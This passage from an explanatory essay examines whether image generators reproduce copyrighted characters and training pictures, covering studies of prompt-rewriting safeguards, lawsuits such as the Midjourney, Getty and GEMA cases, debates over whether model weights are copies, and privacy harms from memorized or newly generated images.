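The keyword results are more troubling than the description results. Someone who describes a character's clothes, colours and face in 60 words has in effect asked for that character, while someone who types "videogame, plumber" may only want a plumber and would have no reason to suspect that the picture belongs to Nintendo. But the researchers looked for the words most likely to trigger each character, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary users get these characters by accident.

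They also tested two safeguards. In prompt rewriting, which DALL·E already used, a language model rewrites the user's request in more generic terms before the image generator receives it. A negative prompt lists things for the generator to avoid, such as the character's name and associated keywords. On Playground v2.5, rewriting alone cut the number of characters detected, out of 50, from about 30 to 14, and adding negative prompts cut it to about 4. The table gives averages over three runs.

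| Model | Prompt is the character's name | Rewritten prompt plus negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 30.3 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 33.0 | 1.7 |
| PixArt-α | 24.7 | 4.7 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 33.7 | 2.0 |
| VideoFusion (video) | 28.3 | 11.3 |

Rewriting often failed because the new prompt still described the character. The rewritten prompt for Mario removed his name but kept the red shirt, blue overalls, bushy moustache and red cap. Negative prompts require the system to know which character to avoid. The researchers assumed that a developer could work this out from the user's request, but that is hard for a prompt like "videogame, plumber".

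A second score measured whether the picture still had the general traits the user wanted, such as being a plumber, and the safeguards barely changed it. This matters legally because anyone may draw a plumber, and Nintendo owns only a particular one. The scores are only a rough guide to infringement, because a recognisable character doesn't always infringe and GPT-4V, with an error rate of 17.5%, could misjudge about nine characters in every 50. Errors on that scale can't explain a fall from 30 to 4, but they make smaller differences between models unreliable.

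A low near-copy count is weak evidence that a model won't reproduce characters. Webster's search found few copies in DeepFloyd IF's output, yet the model drew about 34 of the 50 characters when He and colleagues prompted it for them. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different prompts, and He and colleagues didn't check whether any of their images were near copies. Still, a developer who had relied on Webster's result would have badly underestimated the copyright risk.

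All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current products. Evidence about a current commercial generator is more likely to come from a lawsuit.

### The studios against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. The studios say that Midjourney's models generate pictures of characters they own, such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson, and they also object to Midjourney training on their works. Midjourney argues that training on pictures of copyrighted characters is fair use, according to a Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026, *Midjourney*). The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has said that they want to stop Midjourney copying their films and television shows, not to stop the technology or shut the company down.

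The judge has combined the cases, and they have not reached trial. One dispute is over what each side must disclose. The studios must hand over documents about their own use of generative AI, but only where it led to images and videos for consumers. Midjourney has asked the court to lift that limit (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). The company argues that if the studios use unlicensed material to train models for internal work such as storyboards, this would show that the practice is customary in their industry.

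Midjourney must in turn hand over its training data. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), someone at the company must also declare under penalty of perjury that it has left nothing out. The studios don't need near copies for their claims about characters, but finding many pictures of Vader in the data would show that Midjourney had access to the character and copied the studios' pictures for training.

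The other open dispute is whether Midjourney is liable for contributing to infringement by its customers, which the studios allege in addition to direct infringement. In July 2026 Midjourney asked the judge to reject the contributory claim. It cited a March Supreme Court ruling, in a case involving Cox, that limited internet service providers' liability for infringement by their subscribers. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reported. The motion was still pending in mid-October. Even if Midjourney wins it, the direct infringement claim remains.

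### Ultraman in two Chinese courts

Chinese courts have held companies liable over generated characters. The two best-known cases concern Ultraman, a superhero from Japanese television. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website offered AI drawing. Users who asked for Ultraman received pictures that kept his distinctive look, and some added new features. The court found that the company had infringed both the right to reproduce the character and the right to adapt it. It ordered the company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and to block such pictures. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data, because the company had used someone else's model and had not trained it.

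The Hangzhou case concerned a platform where users could upload pictures and train small add-on models. Some users had made add-ons that let other people generate images of Ultraman. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform had contributed to its users' infringement and ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan. A higher court in the city upheld the decision in December 2024.

The sums are small, and Chinese courts don't have to follow each other's rulings as US courts follow precedent. But the decisions support the view that there can be infringement without a near copy. The courts asked whether the generated pictures showed the protected character, and nobody had to match them to a particular training picture.

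### Why imitating a style is usually lawful

Copyright protects Darth Vader in any pose, but it generally doesn't protect an artist's style. The US Copyright Act excludes ideas, processes, methods and concepts from protection, and a style is closer to a method than to a work. It is a set of habits of line, colour and composition that an artist can apply to any subject. If the first Impressionists had owned Impressionism, later painters would have needed their permission to paint in that style.

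A model that redraws your holiday photograph with the soft colours and round faces of a Studio Ghibli film has imitated a style. If it also adds Totoro, the studio's furry forest spirit, it has copied a character. A prompt that asks only for a style can produce either result, so a court has to look at the picture.

Style can still count as part of the evidence. In 1976 the artist Saul Steinberg drew a *New Yorker* cover showing the world as seen from Manhattan's Ninth Avenue. The poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* later used a similar view, and in 1987 a federal court in New York found that it infringed. The court treated style as one ingredient of expression, but the poster had also taken the layout and the details of particular buildings. Anyone was free to draw a self-absorbed city's view of the world in a sketchy style.

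Copyright in individual pictures doesn't protect an illustrator from losing commissions to a generator that imitates her style without copying any of her drawings. In its 2025 report on training, the U.S. Copyright Office accepts that copyright doesn't protect style as such. But it suggests that courts should consider this kind of market harm when they decide whether the training was fair use, while acknowledging that this is uncharted territory. On that view, even lawful imitation in the output could weigh against the developer's fair use defense for copying the originals.

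### Copying before the model exists

Developers copy pictures or books to build a training set, and the copyright owners can sue over those copies regardless of what the model later generates. The most expensive example so far is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which book authors sued the company that makes the Claude language models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup considered the training separately from the pirated copies Anthropic had stored in a central library, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains. He held that the training was fair use, and so was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought. But he did not excuse the library's more than seven million pirated copies.

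The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing copies of their books. Anthropic nevertheless agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over how it had acquired and kept pirated copies, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, calls this a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. That overstates the settlement's significance, because the judge had found the training itself lawful and a settlement sets no precedent.

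Another California judge, Vince Chhabria, also found that training on books was fair use in *Kadrey v. Meta* the same week. But he wrote that such copying will often be illegal because a model can flood the market with competing works. He found that the authors who sued Meta had failed to prove this harm.

A case about a legal search engine went further against the developer. ROSS Intelligence wanted to compete with Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. ROSS's tool answered plain-language questions with passages from court opinions, which are not copyrighted. To teach the tool which passages made good answers, ROSS paid a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. The contractor based many of the memos' questions on Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of legal points.

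On 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld a lower court's finding that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use.

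ROSS had asked the court to consider that its tool "produced only non-infringing outputs", as the question is worded in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. The tool returned only passages from the opinions, so it could not display a headnote. It would have passed any test of its outputs, but ROSS still lost.

The judges described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS set out to compete directly with Westlaw, used its headnotes for a very similar purpose and advertised against its service. The judges also noted that the tool was not generative AI, since it created no new expression. Lawyers still expect the parties in generative AI cases to test the ruling's reach, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Mills reads the decision as ruling out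 fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. If other courts adopted that reading, it could hurt developers of image generators, because photographers and agencies already sell such licences. But because ROSS competed with Westlaw, a court would have plenty of reason to confine the ruling to similar rivals.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which had helped Skyy defeat Ets-Hokin's claim. A headnote writer has few ways to restate a judge's holding in one sentence. The objection is weaker for photographs, because there are usually many ways to photograph a subject.

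No appeals court has yet decided whether training a generative model is fair use. The next important ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is overseeing about a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked him in September 2026 to decide the question without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in November. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works and don't reproduce them. A low rate of near copies would support that argument, so the strict test could help a developer defend its training even though the test can't show that no copying took place.

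Some claims don't depend on fair use. In October 2026 a California judge refused to dismiss a suit by YouTube creators who accuse ByteDance, TikTok's owner, of scraping millions of videos to train its video generators. The judge found it plausible that ByteDance had bypassed some of YouTube's technical protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. US law separately prohibits bypassing such protections, and a company that did so couldn't defend itself by showing that its generated videos look nothing like the ones it scraped.

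## Is a model that can reproduce a picture itself a copy of it?

A developer copies pictures to build a training set, and the trained model may later produce a copy for a user. If the law also treats the file of model weights as a copy of every picture the model can reproduce, the developer may infringe copyright just by creating that file, even if nobody ever asks for those pictures. Anyone who downloads the file would also be copying them.

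Extracting training images from a model is the main evidence of what its weights contain, so the near-copy test bears more directly on this question than on any other in copyright law. Courts disagree about the answer. In November 2025, an English judge ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on. A week later, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics.

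### Why the weights might be a copy

In a definition written for lawyers, Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorized a training item if someone could rebuild a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that item from the model's weights.

Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition is looser than eidetic memorization. It counts any method of reconstruction, including ones not yet invented. Reproducing a substantial portion is enough, so a furniture advertisement reproduced with a different carpet could qualify. The definition sets no limit on duplicates and no distance threshold. They ask only that people judge the model and its output by the same standard of nearness.

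Their legal argument starts from the US Copyright Act, which defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed "by any method now known ...". People must be able to perceive or reproduce the work from that object, with a machine if necessary. A Blu-ray disc of the film *Barbie* is a copy. If you transfer the film to a computer drive, the drive is a copy too, even at a lower resolution and in a different file format, because you can still get enough of the film back out. By the same reasoning, if you can get the Lotz portrait out of Stable Diffusion, the file of weights is a copy of the portrait.

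A person can't see a memorized face by looking at a model's weights, just as they can't see a photograph by looking at the bytes of a JPEG. Whether people could read a work in a copy once mattered to the Supreme Court. In 1908 it held that player-piano rolls, the punched paper that makes a piano play by itself, were parts of a machine and so did not infringe copyright in the music. Congress brought the rolls under copyright the next year.

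A better objection comes from the Act's section on remedies. It lets courts impound infringing copies and, in a separate clause, the moulds, film negatives and other articles used to make copies. A model might belong in the second clause, as a tool for making copies that isn't itself a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a negative is both a tool and a copy. They find it hard to imagine a court excusing someone who sold negatives of a copyrighted photograph on the grounds that negatives aren't finished prints.

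They give more weight to the fact that nobody can make a complete list of what a model has memorized, while anyone can index a folder of JPEGs by opening each file. This makes the copies harder to find, but it is weaker evidence that they aren't there, since a badly catalogued archive still holds its photographs.

### The toothpick

The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI by comparing ChatGPT to a toothpick. He joked that, by the newspaper's reasoning, the toothpick company infringes too, because you can find today's lead article by measuring the right part of a toothpick precisely enough, turning the number into binary code and translating the code into English.

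Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a toothpick can yield any text, depending on how it is measured, so the text comes from whoever chooses the measurement. Similarly, a program that returns whatever a user types can produce any text, but the text comes from the user. They asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and then a parody about a diner that they had just made up. It repeated both equally well, so the repetition was no evidence that it had memorized either.

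The Lotz portrait is different. A prompt of 15 characters can't have supplied the photograph, so the photograph must have come from the model.

### How much does the user contribute?

Haviv and colleagues deny that a successful extraction proves that the weights contain a copy. They accept that a trained model holds information about its training data, and that some models do contain copies. Their example is the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a new item by comparing it with stored examples, so the training data is the model.

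Haviv and colleagues doubt that a memorizing model is a copy, partly because courts have cared about how people retrieve a work. A PDF or an MP3 counts as a copy because standard software reproduces it exactly. An extraction attack is noisy and unreliable, and draws on things the researcher already knows. They compare the model to an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key. The encrypted file holds exactly as much information as the original, but arguably isn't a copy.

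Their other reason is volition, the user's deliberate act of copying. In the *Netcom* case (1995), a court held that an internet provider did not directly infringe when its system automatically made temporary copies of what users posted. In the *Cablevision* case (2008), a cable company let subscribers record programmes on its equipment, and the court held that because the subscribers chose the programmes, they were the ones who made the recordings. Haviv and colleagues conclude that extraction shows only that a model holds data from which someone could make an infringing copy with further deliberate effort.

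The volition cases settle who made a copy, so they could help an image company when a user's prompt produces one. They help less with the weights, which were fixed in training, before any user was involved. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper mention a version of the volition argument that fits the weights better. Nobody at the company decided to keep any particular picture, so a court might find that keeping it was not a volitional act. A plaintiff would answer that the company chose the training data and ran the training, and that researchers have warned about memorization for years.

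The point about prior knowledge depends on how much the researcher supplied. In the VAR study, the model received part of each picture, which is a lot of help, while Carlini and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion only captions. But the VAR method failed on pictures from outside the training set, so the help alone can't explain the results.

Haviv and colleagues also point to studies that reconstruct what a person is looking at from brain scans. The scans contain information about the picture, yet nobody would say the brain contains a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper reply that in those studies a separate system, trained on other images, turns the brain signals into a picture, whereas in an extraction the model under study generates the picture. Their reply holds for experiments that use ordinary prompts, but it would not hold for inversion, in which software searches for inputs that reproduce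 a picture the researcher already has.

Cooper and Grimmelmann offer a competing example to the encrypted PDF. The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 CE buried papyrus scrolls that are too fragile to unroll, and scholars have recently begun to read them with scanners and machine learning. On their view, the scrolls were copies of the texts all along. If so, a model can be a copy of a picture today even if nobody finds out how to extract it for another ten years. The two examples conflict only about works that nobody can yet retrieve. Once someone has typed a name and received the photograph, the model is a copy of it under either example.

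### A copy only if it is easy to get out

In an article published in November 2026, Mark Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work if, and only if, someone can extract that work with relatively little effort. Lemley is a Stanford law professor who has represented defendants in several of these cases, including *Andersen*, and Cooper is the computer scientist who wrote the earlier essay with Grimmelmann.

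They don't think the wording of the Copyright Act settles the matter, partly because the wording contradicts itself. The Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed", and defines a work as fixed when someone embodies it "by or under the authority of the author". Courts have sensibly ignored the literal reading, under which only authorised copies are copies and nobody could infringe by making one.

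Their clearest evidence comes from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that anyone can download from Meta. When they gave it a short piece of the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, and it does so each time they run the same procedure. A court would probably say that this model contains a copy of the book, or at least near-perfect blueprints for one. But when they tried the same thing with *Sandman Slim*, a Richard Kadrey novel that was also in the training data, the model wrote a different story about the same hero. They think the model contains no copy of that novel in any meaningful legal sense, as far as current methods can tell.

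The hard cases are works that a model reproduces only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Suppose one attempt in a thousand reproduces a passage. The other 999 texts weren't stored in the model beforehand, since a model can generate more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lemley and Cooper think it would be odd to say that the thousandth was. They describe the model in such a case as holding a set of ingredients. But they also see the opposing argument, because the memorized passage is vastly more likely to appear than any particular one of the others. Their highest estimate of the odds that a model would generate a passage from a book it had never trained on was about 1 in 10 quadrillion.

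Older cases offer only loose analogies. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that a living garden changes too much to be fixed, a decision that Lemley and Cooper think went too far. Courts have protected video game scenes even though each player sees a different sequence, because the images are stored in a definite form. Lemley and Cooper contrast those games with *No Man's Sky*, whose software creates each planet when the player arrives, and doubt that a court would say the unvisited planets were already in the game. An image generator resembles *No Man's Sky* when it draws something new, but when it has memorized a photograph, it is more like a game in which every player who arrives finds the same planet.

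They find their own conclusion unsatisfying. Whether a model contains a copy would depend on the model, the work and the current state of extraction research, so a developer could not know in advance which owners to pay. Checking also takes a lot of computation. In one project, they and their colleagues used more than a year of graphics processor time to test about 0.1% of Books3, a collection of around 200,000 pirated books. A model could also infringe copyright because of a copy that nobody ever sees.

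Like Haviv and colleagues, they would prefer a rule based on whether the output infringes, but they doubt that this is the law now. Courts have protected unpublished letters, so a work can be protected without reaching the public, and the same definition of fixing applies to infringing copies. Congress could change the definition, but they worry that lobbyists would make the rest of the Act worse.

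### How easy is it to get a picture out?

Lemley and Cooper write mainly about books, and their line is harder to draw for pictures, but some cases are clear. The headline about Sylvester Stallone, used as a prompt, produced the same picture whatever the seed, and 86 of the 500 memorized prompts on Webster's list reliably do something similar. Those pictures are easy to extract if anything in Stable Diffusion is.

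The pictures that Carlini and colleagues extracted can be less reliable. A caption made their list if at least ten of its 500 images nearly matched one another, which is 2%. Someone who generated 50 images from a caption that just met this requirement would have this chance of getting at least one near copy:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

So that person would need dozens of attempts, not thousands, but would also have to know the caption. A judge could reasonably call this easy or hard.

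Lemley and Cooper treat getting the same book from the same query each time as a sign of a copy. Image software also gives the same picture each time if the prompt, seed and settings are the same. Finding the right seed may take a researcher hundreds of attempts, but once she publishes it, anyone with the model can get the near copy in one. A court that asked how much effort extraction takes would have to decide whether to count the researcher's effort or the next person's.

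### What the courts had in front of them

The courts that have faced this question had very different evidence.

| Case | Court | Ruling on the model | Evidence of reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | High Court, London, November 2025 | Not an infringing copy | Generated images with Getty's trade mark |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Regional court, Munich, November 2025 | Contains copies of lyrics | Lyrics in ChatGPT's answers |
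| *GEMA v. Suno* | Regional court, Munich, 2026 | Reproduction in the model | Generated songs resembling well-known ones |
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* | Federal court, California | None yet | The 2023 extraction study |

By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and it dropped its claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. This left its claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an article that the defendant knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs.

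Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this. She accepted that training on copyrighted works alters the weights, but found that afterwards "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Since Getty had not claimed otherwise, the parties never tested that finding against evidence of extraction. The finding is wrong as a general description of Stable Diffusion, because researchers have extracted about a hundred of its training pictures, though none of them was Getty's. Getty did get the model to reproduce its trade mark by imitating the grammar and structure of its own captions, which Haviv and colleagues cite as an example of using prior knowledge.

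According to the judgment, a single training image has only a limited effect on the weights. This is true of a picture that appears once in the training data, but it can mislead when a picture appears 5,000 times.

In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", as Tobitt (2025) reported. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a model trained abroad on unlicensed works could count as an infringing copy in the UK, as CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. Every unlicensed photograph in the training set could count, whether or not the model can reproduce it, so the near-copy test would be irrelevant.

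GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT returned the lyrics of well-known German songs in reply to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics in the answers infringed copyright and that, under EU law, the models themselves contained copies of them. OpenAI has appealed. Haviv and colleagues note that the judges relied heavily on computer science research about memorization.

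The Munich and London decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that the model had memorized the works, while Getty, the claimant in London, didn't argue that the model had memorized anything. If Getty had shown that typing a caption returned its own photograph, Smith would have had to deal with the question that the Munich judges answered.

In 2023, Judge Orrick dismissed an early version of the claim in *Andersen*, in which the artists argued that the model was a derivative work (a new work based on theirs) simply because it was trained on their pictures. Lemley and Cooper explain that US courts have generally rejected this argument because a derivative work must itself be substantially similar to the original, and a model as a whole doesn't resemble each work it was trained on.

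The artists then amended their complaint and quoted Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, who boasted in 2022 of squeezing two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, too little for the file to hold most of them, though it could still hold a few. In 2024 Orrick let the amended claims proceed, finding that the possibility that the model held the works only as mathematical representations didn't prevent this at that stage. He has not decided whether the model holds the works, and he won't hear arguments on ending the case without a trial until September 2027.

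The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, could eventually affect the German cases through *Like Company v. Google*. In that case, a press publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced its articles at greater length than the law allows. Google answers that Gemini does not store or retrieve copies of articles, according to William Fry. A Hungarian court has asked the Court of Justice about reproduction, making works available to the public and the exception for text and data mining, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm representing Google.

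In a 2026 opinion advising the court, Advocate General Szpunar found that chatbots may infringe publishers' rights when they reuse press publications in real time, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. The finding concerns outputs and doesn't establish that Gemini's weights contain anyone's articles. A chatbot that fetches an article while answering can copy it even if its weights hold none of it. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, and the European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, has urged them to be cautious because the facts of the case are unclear.

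### Which pictures would count

If more courts follow the Munich one, only owners whose work can be extracted from a model will be able to say that the model is a copy of it. The 2023 search extracted about a hundred pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. An illustrator whose drawing is among the millions of others in the training set could still sue over the copies that Stability AI made for training, but she would have no evidence that the weights contain a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann would say that the model may have memorized the drawing anyway. Under the rule that Lemley and Cooper expect, her claim about the weights would probably fail, because a drawing that determined researchers can't extract isn't easy to extract.

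For a model to contain a copy of a picture, the picture has to be extractable, but the number of times it appears in the training data is irrelevant. Heavily repeated pictures are the most likely to count as copies, so a developer who reports no eidetic memorization at k = 1 has shown very little about whether its model contains copies. The distance threshold of 0.15 is also too strict, because it applies to the whole frame, while copyright covers a substantial part of a work.

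Even if the weights are a copy, the developer may not be liable. The picture may be in the public domain, or the developer may have a licence. Courts have often found it fair use to store works that a computer system never displays, and Cooper and Grimmelmann think fair use is a better defence than pretending the model holds no copy. Lemley and Cooper think many of the arguments for fair use in training also apply to the weights, although a model, unlike a training set, is usually a commercial product. A court might also dismiss the copy as trivial if users can't practically get at it, for instance because a filter blocks it. That would extend the present rule, which courts mostly apply to small or barely visible borrowings.

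The results could be odd for the Lotz portrait, whose licence lets anyone share it with credit. If the weights of Stable Diffusion are a copy of the portrait, anyone who passes them on is sharing it without credit, because a file of weights doesn't name the portrait's source. Thousands of people may then have breached the licence without knowing that the photograph existed.

If a model counts as a copy of the pictures it memorized, people who publish their weights would be worse off than companies that keep them on a server. In the United States, every download would create a new copy of each memorized picture. The makers of OpenJourney and Realistic Vision would face the same problem, because their models still reproduce pictures that Stable Diffusion 1 had memorized. The UK could end up in a similar position for a different reason. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability AI's weights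 enter the country only with the downloadable version, because the web version runs on servers abroad. Lemley and Cooper see no good reason to burden open models more, but think a strict reading of US law leads to that result.

Fictional characters could extend the theory that a model is itself a copy beyond what a near-copy test detects. Cooper and Grimmelmann set aside new pictures of Darth Vader because they match no training image. But copyright protects the character as well as the stills, and a model may draw him far more reliably than it reproduces any one photograph of him. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the Ninth Circuit held that files containing new levels for a computer game infringed copyright, although they held none of the game's artwork, because the game used them to build new scenes from that artwork. A studio could make a similar argument about weights that produce Vader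 on request, even if nobody can extract a frame of *Star Wars* from them.

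## Does the near-copy test capture harm to privacy?

Carlini and colleagues designed the near-copy test with privacy in mind, and it suits privacy better than copyright in one situation. If a model returns a confidential photograph, the near copy is very good evidence of a leak. But the copies they printed show public figures who chose to put the pictures online. Some of the worst harm people have done with image generators came from new pictures, which didn't have to match anything in the training data.

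### A publicity portrait and a patient's photograph

Most of the pictures extracted from Stable Diffusion showed recognisable people, but Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "no one appears to be immediately harmed" by the lack of privacy in the models of the time. The Lotz portrait shows how a model can copy a picture of a recognisable person without immediate harm, because Wikipedia already displayed the original to anyone who looked her up.

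A theory called contextual integrity explains why this copy seems harmless. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist, set it out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain how surveillance in public places can violate privacy even though it records only what passers-by can see. On her view, privacy doesn't mean secrecy. It means that information about people moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she describes each movement of information by five features:

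- the subject, meaning the person the information is about,
- the sender,
- the recipient,
- the type of information,
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition on which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality or sale.

Nissenbaum says explicitly that a leak of data isn't a privacy harm in itself. It is one only if the data moved inappropriately. Lotz's ministry released her portrait to the public, and the model passes it on to members of the public. The model drops the credit that the licence requires, but that requirement protects the copyright owner and doesn't govern who may see her face.

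In September 2022, an artist known as Lapine searched for herself in LAION-5B, which lists 5.8 billion images, and found two before-and-after pictures of her face. Her doctor had taken them in 2013 for her clinical record, and she had signed a form allowing their use only in her own file. The doctor died in 2018, and she suspects that someone then stole the pictures and put them online, according to The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample*. She has a rare condition that she preferred to keep private.

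| Feature | In the clinic | In the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Lapine | Lapine |
| Sender | Lapine | An unknown website, then automated scrapers |
| Recipient | Her doctor | Anyone who uses the set |
| Type of information | A clinical record | A web picture with a caption |
| Transmission principle | For her own file only | Collection without notice or consent |

Everything except the subject changed. Lapine's pictures aren't unusual, since The Decoder found pictures of many other patients in the set by searching for disease names.

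The harm to Lapine began before any model trained on her pictures, when they reached people she had never agreed to show them to. The near-copy test could show only whether a model had spread them further, so finding no copies would not mean she was unharmed. Carlini and colleagues knew that LAION contained patients' pictures, but they reported none among those they extracted.

Nissenbaum rejects the argument she sums up as "public is public", which here would mean that everyone was free to use the photographs because they were on the open web. Court records have long been open to anyone who visited the courthouse, but putting them online changes who reads them and how. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, two US law professors, likewise argue in *The Great Scrape* that privacy law regularly protects publicly available data, so it shouldn't exempt scrapers.

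Nissenbaum's theory also explains why the harm extends beyond Lapine. Patients who fear that their records will reach people who shouldn't see them may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which damages their own health and sometimes other people's. But Nissenbaum allows that a new use of information may break a norm and still do enough good to justify changing it. For example, a hospital might be justified in training a diagnostic model on patients' scans, with proper safeguards.

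The theory has become perhaps the dominant account of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science, according to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an article critical of it. It works best where norms are old and clear, as they are in medicine. But there is no settled norm about training image generators on the holiday photographs people post. Nissenbaum answers that you can still trace where the information goes and ask whose interests and which social purposes this serves. That is reasonable, but two people who accept the theory could still disagree about the holiday photographs.

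### What a copied picture can do to someone

In *Understanding Privacy* (2008), Solove compares privacy problems to members of a family, who resemble one another without all sharing any single feature. He lists sixteen problems in four groups, which cover collecting information, processing it, spreading it, and intruding on people's lives. He argues that courts looking for one essence of privacy confuse different problems or miss some entirely.

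His categories are useful for pictures because images at the same pixel distance from their originals can cause different harms, which the categories distinguish. One of these harms is exposure, which Enterprivacy Consulting Group's chart *A Taxonomy of Privacy* defines as "revealing an individual's nudity, grief, or bodily functions". If a man posts intimate photographs of his former girlfriend, other people repost them on hundreds of websites, and an image generator later returns one of them, every new viewer adds to the exposure.

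The strict test uses the duplicate count k to separate private pictures from famous ones, but k is misleading in this case. Her photograph has a high k because people kept abusing her, and the duplicates also make a model more likely to memorize it. Under a strict limit such as k = 1, the copy wouldn't count as eidetic memorization. A researcher who used low k as a sign of privacy risk would therefore exclude one of the most harmful copies a model could produce.

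Deleted pictures raise a different problem. LAION distributes links, so if you delete a photograph from your website, people who download the set later can't get it from that link, but a model that has already trained on it may still reproduce it. Solove's categories for this include increased accessibility, secondary use (using information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for) and exclusion (giving people no notice of how others handle their information, or no say in it). A near copy would be useful evidence that deleting the original hadn't been enough.

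A picture can also do harm when only the words around it change. Suppose a model answered the prompt "convicted fraudster" with a near copy of a staff portrait that an innocent accountant's employer had published. The new words would make the portrait a false accusation, which Solove calls distortion. If a model returned a real patient's portrait in response to the name of her disease, it might disclose something true. The distance measure compares only pictures, so a copied portrait scores the same beside a job title, a diagnosis or an accusation.

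### A new picture of Barack Obama

Pictures that fail the test can also cause harm. Carlini and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "A Photograph of Barack Obama" and got a recognisable picture of him. The four closest training pictures were each more than 0.3 away, over twice the threshold for a near copy. A distance of 0.3 means a typical error of about 76 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with about eight for the Lotz portrait.

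The Obama picture therefore doesn't count as memorized. Carlini and colleagues added that the ability to generate new, recognisable pictures of particular people could still harm their privacy. They didn't say how, and it's hard to see much harm in an ordinary portrait of a former president. The ability would matter more if the picture showed him taking a bribe, or showed someone who isn't famous.

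The paper uses "memorized" a little inconsistently here. Elsewhere the researchers say that prompting with a person's name can produce that person's face only if the face was in the training set and the model memorized it. The model had evidently learned Obama's face and its link to his name, but it hadn't memorized any one photograph in their sense. The near-copy test is designed to detect stored pictures, so it can't measure how well a model has learned a face.

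Replacing pixel distance with face recognition would catch the Obama picture, but it would also flag every acceptable picture of him, such as one made for a school project. The test would then measure likeness without showing whether anyone was harmed.

Private people have less to fear from a prompt that contains only their name, since the model was probably trained on few pictures of them with that name attached. But users can supply pictures themselves. In a report on photographs of real children in LAION-5B, Fortune (2024) described a warning that one or two images are now enough to make a convincing clone of a child.

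### Was this picture in the training set?

A model can reveal something about a picture without producing any image of it. In membership inference, someone who already has a picture checks whether the model trained on it. The result is sensitive if being in the training set reveals something private. If a clinic trained a model only on photographs of its HIV patients, proof that your photograph was in the set would disclose your diagnosis. The same proof would usually reveal little for LAION, whose list of links is public.

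The simplest way to test whether a picture was in the training set is to measure the model's error on it. Training reduces the error on the pictures a model sees, so an unusually small error suggests that the picture was one of them. But some pictures, such as a plain blue sky, are easy for any model and have a small error whether or not they were in the training set. A single cut-off can therefore misclassify easy pictures as training pictures.

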